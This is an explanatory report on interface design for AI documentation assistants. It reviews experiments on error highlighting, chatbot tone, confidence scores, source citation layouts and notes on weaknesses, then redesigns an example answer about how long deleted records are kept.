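| Display | Right choice on the last task | Reliability rating, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 26% | 4.1 |
| Red only | 53% | 3.8 |
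| Red and green | 58% | 4.0 |

Both forms of highlighting roughly doubled accuracy, mainly because people who saw red highlighting asked again. Among people with highlighting who first asked for the full comparison, 5 of 24 asked a useful follow-up on the second task, when the tool was mostly right, and 15 of 31 did so on the last task.

The experiment shows that people can use an accurate warning about a specific number, but not that a company can produce one. The researchers made sure the warning was good by giving the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one on the last task. Errors therefore tended to appear in red, and asking again usually fixed them. In a real assistant, some errors would appear in green, and asking again might return the same wrong number from the same outdated page.

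Bo and colleagues got a weaker result when they colored every word to which the model had given a low probability, in good and bad advice alike, without matching the highlighting to the errors. On the logic questions, people rejected more of the bad advice (62%, up from 44%). They also followed less of the good advice (52%, down from 66%), though this drop was not statistically significant, and rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful.

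These results don't necessarily conflict with Li and Aral's finding that highlighting lowered trust. Li and Aral collected ratings, and people who give lower ratings may judge answers better, worse or equally well. Ratings also fell slightly with highlighting in the car experiment, but the sample of 120 was too small to show whether those falls were real. Only people's choices of car showed that they had caught an error. Those who saw highlighting did as well as the other group when the tool was right, so they weren't just rejecting whatever it told them.

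The group that saw only red highlighting gave the lowest of the three reliability ratings, 3.8, but answered correctly on the last task about twice as often as the group that gave the highest rating. A company that tested highlighting only with a satisfaction survey might therefore drop a feature that works.

### Tone as a sign of confidence

An answer can also convey confidence through its tone. GOV.UK Chat's bare "No" about repaying a winter fuel payment sounded certain, although the answer depended on the user's other income. A friendly tone may have a similar effect to an explicit claim to be right.

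In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer. About half the answers were right, and participants could search the web. Half of them had a neutral chatbot, while the others had a warm one that gave the same information but opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and closed with an offer to keep talking.

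When the chatbot was wrong, warmth roughly doubled the odds that a person would choose its answer, though the true effect could be anything from a slight increase to nearly four times the odds. Warmth had a similar effect when the chatbot was right, but that result narrowly missed statistical significance. Most likely, warmth makes people agree with the chatbot more in general, which does harm when the answer is wrong and good when it is right.

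When the chatbot was wrong, warmth did not significantly reduce the number of correct answers. This is only limited reassurance, because each question had four options and people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer often chose another wrong one. In documentation, a person who disagrees with the answer can usually check the manual, so agreeing with a wrong answer may do more harm.

Participants were poor at judging when to doubt the chatbot. Those who thought a question was too hard for it agreed with it much less often, but the difference was similar whether the chatbot was right or wrong. If users can't tell when to doubt an answer, its tone shouldn't be their only clue. An operator can at least keep the tone constant and remove friendly phrases that appear whether or not the answer is sound.

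### Where a confidence figure could come from

A documentation assistant produces several numbers that could serve as a confidence figure, and each can be high when the answer is wrong.

| Possible basis | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Search score | How closely a passage resembles the question | A similar page for the wrong version |
| Support check | Whether the passage contains the statement | An outdated page |
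| Word probabilities | How likely the model was to produce that wording | A wrong number copied correctly from the page |
| Repeated answers | Whether the model gives the same answer each time | An error it makes every time |
| The model's own rating | The confidence it states when asked | Mistakes it isn't aware of |
| Test results | How often experts marked similar answers right | Anything unusual about this answer |

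The search score helps indicate whether the assistant found the right page, and the support check helps indicate whether that page backs the statement. Only the test results directly measure whether answers are true, and they apply to a group of answers rather than the answer the user is reading.

The probability that a model will produce certain words may not be what users have in mind when they think of uncertainty, as Kim and colleagues point out. If a model is equally likely to write "30 days" and "thirty days", each has a probability of at most 50%, even if the model would never give a different period. Conversely, a model given an old page that says "14 days" may assign that number a probability close to 100%.

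The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is. In 2024, Kim and colleagues reviewed research that found models were often overconfident. In Şenol's 2026 tests of declining to answer, models rated their confidence in the facts behind each answer. On questions about common misconceptions, about 90% of answers with an average rating of 0.90 or more were right, compared with about 74% of those rated between 0.80 and 0.90. On harder questions from real searches, only 67% of answers rated 0.90 or more were right.

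The two sets of questions were tested on different groups of models, the ratings were for the supporting facts rather than the final answer, and the models had no documents to read, so these figures are a rough guide to a documentation assistant. They suggest that a rating of "90%" can be close to accurate on one kind of question and far too high on another, so a company can't rely on a calibration figure someone else measured on different questions.

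The company can test how accurate its own assistant's confidence figures are. It would collect answers that the assistant marks "80% sure", have experts judge them and count how many are right. If the true rate is 80%, a sample of 100 will usually give a result between 72% and 88%, and a sample of 25 between 64% and 96%. If only 65% are right, the interface can show 65% instead of 80%. This corrects the number but doesn't make the assistant better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The company would have to repeat the test after changing the model or a large part of the manual, and test topics separately if their error rates differ.

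For many answers, a plain description of the problem would be more useful than a percentage. "The only page I found is for version 2.0" shows the customer what is in doubt and what to do about it. "I found two pages that give different periods" does the same for a conflict between sources.

Experts at a workshop described in *Un-trusting the Chat* (von Reeken, Salous and Abdenebaoui, 2025) proposed other formats: color-coded source references, signs of relevance without numbers, and wording that adapts to how uncertain the system is. These were ideas to build and evaluate later, so there is no evidence from the workshop on whether they help people decide which answers to believe.

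Companies may also be reluctant to be so specific. Blanchard and colleagues note that telling users outright when no source data exist has changed users' behavior in experiments, but they think an organization's assistant is unlikely to do so on its own. A company that replaces a general warning like "AI can make mistakes" with a statement about a particular answer, such as "The only page I found is for version 2.0," may reveal that its manual is out of date.

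## Whether people check, and which layouts help them

A warning such as "The only page I found is for version 2.0" appears in the text the customer is already reading, whereas a source link helps only customers who use it. Documentation assistants produce checkable answers by default, meaning that users could compare the answers with their sources. How often users do this depends partly on how much work the layout leaves to them.

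### Four costs between a link and a check

To check an answer, a user has to notice the link, open it, find the relevant passage and judge whether the passage supports the answer. GOV.UK Chat's "check this answer" label, for example, pointed users to its links, but they still had to do the other three steps themselves.

Even people with a duty to check sources find it hard. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) surveyed 203 reviewers of academic papers about checking citations. Of these, 178 cited lack of time, 128 struggled to find the exact supporting passage, 96 said checking took substantial mental effort, and 82 had trouble accessing the cited paper. An online manual is easy to access, but a sentence about one plan can be just as hard to find on a long page of settings.

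The success rates at each step multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of customers who receive a wrong answer notice the link, 10% of those open it, 60% of those find the passage, and 80% of those judge it correctly. Customers would then catch about 4% of wrong answers (0.8 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.8). If everyone who found the passage judged it correctly, the figure would rise only to about 5%. Printing the passage beside the answer removes the need to open a page and search it. If half of customers read the printed passage and 80% of those judge it correctly, they would catch 40% of wrong answers. Removing the step that the fewest customers complete can therefore help more than improving any other step.

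### How often people open a source

In web search, people almost never open the sources of an AI answer. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues recorded the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 (*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, 2026). About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, and people clicked a cited source in about 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with an overview and 15% of visits to pages without one.

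The 1% figure is probably somewhat low, because Chapekis and colleagues collected the results pages in April, after the browsing took place, and counted only clicks on the first three cited links. The comparison of 8% with 15% is observational, and people may see overviews mainly on searches that a short answer can settle, but the difference remained after adjustment for the length and wording of the search. In a randomized experiment by Agarwal and Sen, which Xu and colleagues cite in their audit of AI Overviews, overviews also reduced clicks on ordinary results, by 38%, and did not make users more satisfied.

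An assistant that searches one organization's documents may get more people to check its sources. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on The Washington Post's website with 37,561 readers in late 2024. All of them searched the newspaper's archive, and a randomly chosen group also saw, above the usual results, an AI answer citing up to five articles. These readers opened a cited article after about 14% of searches. They opened ordinary results 21 percentage points less often than the other group, and more often searched again without opening anything.

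Of the field evidence, this comes from the setting most like a documentation assistant, but people who search a newspaper often want an article to read. Lee and colleagues point out that readers may click for more detail, to verify the answer or to fill a gap in it, and that those who don't click may be satisfied or may have lost interest. Readers can't compare an answer with a page they haven't seen, so these click rates are best treated as a rough upper limit on how often people check answers against the cited pages.

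People open more sources in experiments. In the study with the invented model Theta, Kim and colleagues gave each of the 308 participants links on four questions, and participants opened at least one link about 26% of the time. Of the participants, 189 never opened a link. The 45 who opened at least one link on every question, about 15% of the group, account for 57% of the cases in which anyone looked at a source.

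In the same researchers' think-aloud study, where they watched people use ChatGPT, the rate was 64%. The questions and chatbot were different, but people probably also check more when someone is watching. That is a reason for caution about people's own reports. In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 US AI users, most said they verify AI answers at least some of the time, which can be true even if they open almost no links.

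### What people gain by checking

Participants in the Theta experiment who opened a link answered more accurately, particularly when Theta was wrong.

| What participants had | Correct when Theta was right | Correct when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No links | 72.7% | 19.5% |
| Links, none opened | 74.8% | 24.2% |
| Links, at least one opened | 81.7% | 37.0% |

Participants decided for themselves whether to open a link, so more careful people may account for part of the gain. Even though the linked pages were real, relevant and generally accurate, people who opened one still gave Theta's wrong answer to a yes-or-no question 63% of the time (bottom right figure). Some of them must have missed or misjudged the relevant passage.

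When people opened a link, they spent an average of 2.1 minutes on a question, compared with 1.1 minutes when they didn't, and their overall accuracy was 60.1% compared with 49.2%. If checking caused the whole difference in accuracy, each additional correct answer took about nine extra minutes of work. Many customers with a question about deleted records would reasonably decide not to spend that long.

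In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave participants little choice about whether to check. They asked 560 people to rate the accuracy of nine AI-written answers from 1 to 5. One group saw only the answers. Another also saw a picture of the top three Google results for each question, with no links to open. A third had to run a search and upload a picture of the results.

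| What people saw | True answers | Minor falsehoods | Major falsehoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Answer beside search results | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Answer and their own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Search results made people doubt false answers without making them doubt true ones. Results shown beside the answer made people doubt false answers roughly as much as searches they ran themselves. Only the people who ran their own searches rated true answers higher. Nahar and colleagues suspect that the others distrusted evidence that an AI system gave to confirm its own answer.

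About nine in ten of the search results contained a correct answer, so the experiment shows how much good evidence helps people who see it, but not how many would look for it. Even with that evidence, the average rating for minor falsehoods stayed above 3, the middle of the scale. A wrong plan limit in an otherwise accurate answer would be an error of this kind.

Both groups with search results also rated the AI system lower overall, at about 3.3 out of 5 compared with 3.55. A company that adds evidence to its answers could therefore see its satisfaction scores fall because customers notice mistakes in those answers.

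People can spot some errors without checking a source. Kim and colleagues found that three of the twelve explanations for Theta's wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered "yes" when asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts the share at roughly half. Participants agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent and 83.3% when it was consistent. The contradictions arose by chance in three particular questions, so those questions may have been easier in other ways. Still, software could look for clashing numbers within an answer and point them out without users having to leave the page.

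### Where to put the source

*Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026) compared four layouts in an experiment with 372 people. Participants talked to a chatbot with web search and wrote a short essay on a US policy question, such as whether the government should provide universal health care. Every layout had numbered markers in the text and offered each source's title, website and a short excerpt, but the layouts differed in where those details appeared.

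| Layout | Where the details appear | Sources opened per person | Openings per 100 citations shown | Total reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsible list | Behind a button above the answer | 4.5 | 17 | 69 seconds |
| Hover card | In a box when the user points at a marker | 1.2 | 5 | 23 seconds |
| Footer | Below the answer | 2.2 | 9 | 41 seconds |
| Aligned sidebar | Beside the text, level with the marker | 2.6 | 10 | 52 seconds |

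In every layout, participants opened the full text of less than one source per round of conversation, even though the task pushed them toward sources. They had to watch a video on how to use their layout, go through at least four rounds with the chatbot, and cite at least four different sources. Most met the citation requirement largely from the titles and excerpts.

The totals He and Liu report for full-text openings vary almost fourfold across the layouts, although they describe the rate as uniform. This is most likely because people with the collapsible list had to click to see anything, while people with hover cards could read an excerpt without clicking. Fewer openings therefore don't necessarily mean less checking, since a user who finds the supporting sentence in the excerpt may not need the rest of the page.

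People who used the footer cited fewer sources after the fourth message, although they kept writing for as long as before. By then the earlier sources were further up the conversation, and He and Liu think the effort of going back for them put people off.

Reported trust did not differ significantly between the layouts, but that does not establish that the layouts affect trust equally. People who saw few citations also rated the sidebar less useful than the collapsible list. He and Liu therefore go too far when they conclude that designers have a "safe zone" in which they can ask users for more effort without losing their trust or satisfaction.

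Essays by people with the sidebar scored higher for critical thinking than essays by people with the collapsible list when the chatbot gave many citations, but lower when it gave few. Based on the published estimates, the crossover was at roughly 18 citations over the whole conversation, though rounding makes this uncertain. Participants saw about 26 on average. A documentation assistant that gives two links per answer would usually stay well below 18, so these results count against using a sidebar there.

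Even that is tentative, because a language model, GPT-5.1, scored the essays, and the experiment did not assign the number of citations each person got, which depended on their questions and the chatbot's replies. Writing an essay on health policy also requires weighing several sources, while answering a question about a retention period usually takes one sentence from one page.

### Notes that point out weaknesses

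An assistant can describe an answer's weaknesses so that users don't have to find them. Łajewska and Balog tested this by showing people pairs of answers, one of them deliberately worse, and asking which they trusted more. People then saw the same pair with truthful notes and chose again. Depending on the pair, the notes described where the whole answer came from, the support for each statement, or topics the answer had missed.

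In 300 comparisons, people trusted the better answer more 84 times without notes and 165 times with them. They switched from the worse answer to the better one 69 times. Each type of note had 100 comparisons, with 27 switches for notes on support for each statement, 23 for notes on origin and 19 for notes on missing topics.

The wording of the notes made the choice fairly easy for anyone who took them at face value. For an answer written from model memory, one note began "The response has no traceable origin". A note on coverage said that the answer "focuses on just one aspect" and named a topic it might have missed. People also saw the same pair twice, which may have suggested that the researchers expected them to change their choice. Surprisingly, they still failed to choose the better answer in 135 of the 300 comparisons. Some explained in comments that they liked the worse answer because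 it was clearer or gave more practical advice, or that they thought sources were irrelevant to a matter of opinion.

Only 21 crowd workers took part, and six of them made 180 of the 300 comparisons, so the result could depend heavily on those six workers' habits. Applying it also requires a system that can detect weak answers. Łajewska and Balog knew which answers were weak because they had made them.

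Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested far more detailed notes in PaperTrail, their research tool that matches claims in an answer with claims in scientific papers. It marks claims in the answer that it finds no support for and shows claims from the papers that the answer left out. In the comparison tool, users could click a sentence in the answer to see its source text. Twenty-six NASA researchers used each tool to edit an AI-written text of about 300 words on Mars exploration.

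| Measure | Comparison tool | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the language model, out of 7 | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Similarity of the edited text to the AI's draft, from 0 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Usability rating | 5.05 | 4.48 |

With PaperTrail, researchers' trust in the model and the usability score both fell by a statistically significant amount, but the difference in how much they edited the model's text was not significant. More than half mentioned a lack of time, as they had about 20 minutes per task and the software was slow. One wrote that the time limit made them depend on the AI more. Others found the screen cluttered.

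However, the study measured how many words people changed, not whether they corrected errors. A researcher who checked ten sentences and corrected a single number would look almost the same as one who checked nothing. The study is good evidence that lower trust does not automatically lead to more editing, but it doesn't show whether PaperTrail helped anyone find an error.

A lighter design produced the opposite change in trust. In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked 26 writers, filmmakers and other professionals to develop story ideas about climate change with an AI assistant that quoted research documents. One version showed the quotations as plain text with numbered markers. In the other, software compared each quotation with its source document and underlined it green for a strong match, yellow for a partial one or red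 for a weak one. Clicking an underlined quotation opened the document at that place.

Participants pointed the mouse at citations 21.4 times each in the colored version, compared with 3.5 times in the plain one. Most of this increase comes from how the researchers counted. The plain version had only numbered markers to point at, while 525 of the 555 movements in the colored version were over underlines. Movements over the markers fell from about 90 in the plain version to about 30 in the colored one. Participants opened sources 2.6 times each instead of 1.8, but that difference could easily be chance. Only visits of under 30 seconds rose significantly, from 0.35 to 1.31 per person. Links that lead straight to the passage may make a quick look worthwhile, but the colors, the direct links and an interactive map of the documents were introduced together, so the study can't separate their effects.

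The better result is that people pointed at each red underline more often than at each green one. The software gave 84 of the 1,340 quotations a yellow or red underline, and when the researchers checked those 84 by hand, 79 were wrong. They did not check the green ones, so nobody knows how many errors the software missed. Trust in the assistant rose from 4.58 to 5.11 out of 7, but whether that rise was justified depends on how many of the unchecked quotations were wrong.

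### The deleted-records answer, redesigned

Suppose a customer of the invented database company asks how long it keeps deleted records and whether support staff can restore them. The original assistant replied, "30 days, and support staff can restore them", with one link. A better answer would be:

> The manual gives this rule:
>
> "We keep deleted records for 30 days, or for 7 days on the Basic plan."
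>
> *Deleting records*, version 3.1, last reviewed 2 November 2026. **Open this passage**
>
> The search found nothing in the manual about whether support staff can restore records.

| Element | User's question | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Exact sentence from the page | Does the page contain this? | Experiment, on related designs |
| Version and review date | Is this current? | Deployment experience |
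| The Basic plan's 7 days | Does this apply to me? | Reasoning alone |
| Note on what the search did not find | What is still unanswered? | Experiment, small |
| Link to the passage | Where can I read the rest? | Experiment, small |
| "The manual gives this rule" | Who stands behind this? | Reasoning alone |

Ordinary software should copy the quoted sentence from the page. The customer can then compare the answer with its source without opening anything. Nahar and colleagues' results suggest that evidence beside an answer makes people doubt false answers more, and the chatbot that displayed its calculations on the same page had a similar effect. Neither experiment tested quotations from a manual. If the search picks the old page, though, the customer sees a genuine sentence giving 14 days, which looks more convincing than a paraphrase.

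**Version and date.** The version number protects against that mistake if customers know which version they use. It belongs beside the answer because people can miss notices on the page itself, as the UK's business department found with its withdrawn pages.

**The exception.** GOV.UK Chat's bare "No" about the winter fuel payment shows that assistants can leave out conditions the answer depends on. The case for including the exception still rests on reasoning, because this example doesn't show that customers read a condition when it is there. If the manual covers the Basic plan under a separate heading, the software has to find and quote both passages. Editors can make this easier by stating the exception in the same sentence as the rule. If customers are logged in, the assistant could instead begin with the period for their own plan.

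**What the search did not find.** This note names the missing topic. Łajewska and Balog's notes did the same, and led people to switch to the better answer in 19 of 100 comparisons.

**The link** should open the page at the quoted sentence and highlight it, so the customer doesn't have to do the kind of search that 128 of the 203 reviewers struggled with. The evidence that people use such links is weak, and the best of it is the rise in short visits to sources in Xu, Zhao and colleagues' study.

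"Your records are safe for 30 days" sounds like a promise about the customer's own records, while "The manual gives this rule" reports what is in a document and allows that the rule may not fit the customer's case. None of the experiments above tested this difference in wording. A company that publishes the manual and runs the assistant shouldn't use the second wording as an excuse, because it is still answerable for both, as Air Canada found.

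The redesigned answer has no confidence score because a percentage would need testing on the company's own questions first, and people may misread it. Warren and colleagues interviewed one person who took high confidence to mean that the system had already verified the answer, and who said, "So I wouldn't need to do that".

### Keeping the answer quick

One objection is that people use an assistant to avoid reading the manual, and this answer makes them read some of it. The original reply had 8 words and the new one has 46, so at four words a second it takes nearly ten seconds longer to read.

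Faster checking makes up for only part of that. In *Attribution Gradients* (2025), one participant took 47 seconds to read an answer, open the source and ask a chatbot about it. If checking the manual took as long, the longer answer would save time overall only when more than about one in five customers would otherwise have checked. The click rates from real searches are lower.

The company can shorten the answer by deciding when each element should appear.

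| When to show it | Elements |
|---|---|
| Always | The quoted rule with its exceptions, the version, the link to the passage |
| On request | The surrounding section, the review date, rules for other versions, the list of documents the assistant can search |
| Only when something is wrong | A part of the question with no answer, a page for the wrong version, pages that disagree, a statement with no support |

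A customer who asks only about the period would then see:

> According to the manual (version 3.1): "We keep deleted records for 30 days, or for 7 days on the Basic plan." **Open this passage**

Many users will never see information that they have to click to open. *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (Frommholz, 2026) reports that the 30 participants in a study of an academic search engine rarely expanded the AI summaries. The Basic plan's exception therefore has to be visible without a click, because the customers who need it don't know that they need it. The list of searchable documents can go behind a button, since someone who wants it will probably look for it.

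The colored underlines provide some support for reserving warnings for real problems, since they marked about 6% of quotations as doubtful and drew extra attention to the red ones. PaperTrail's cluttered screen is a reason not to display every check on every answer. But customers will learn to treat the absence of a warning as a good sign, so the company has to know how many problems its software misses. If 50 of 1,000 answers cite an outdated page and the software flags 40 of them, about 1% of the answers without a warning are outdated. If it flags only 10, the figure is 4%, hardly better than the 5% with no warnings.

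At 24 words, the short version takes five or six seconds longer to read than a bare "30 days". The company's assistant gives 10,000 answers a month, so customers would spend about 15 more hours reading in total. In the earlier example, wrong answers cost customers about $3,000 a month. If the new layout prevented half of those losses, it would save $1,500, or roughly $100 for each hour of extra reading. If it prevented a twentieth, it would save $10 an hour, and many customers would be better off with the two-word answer.
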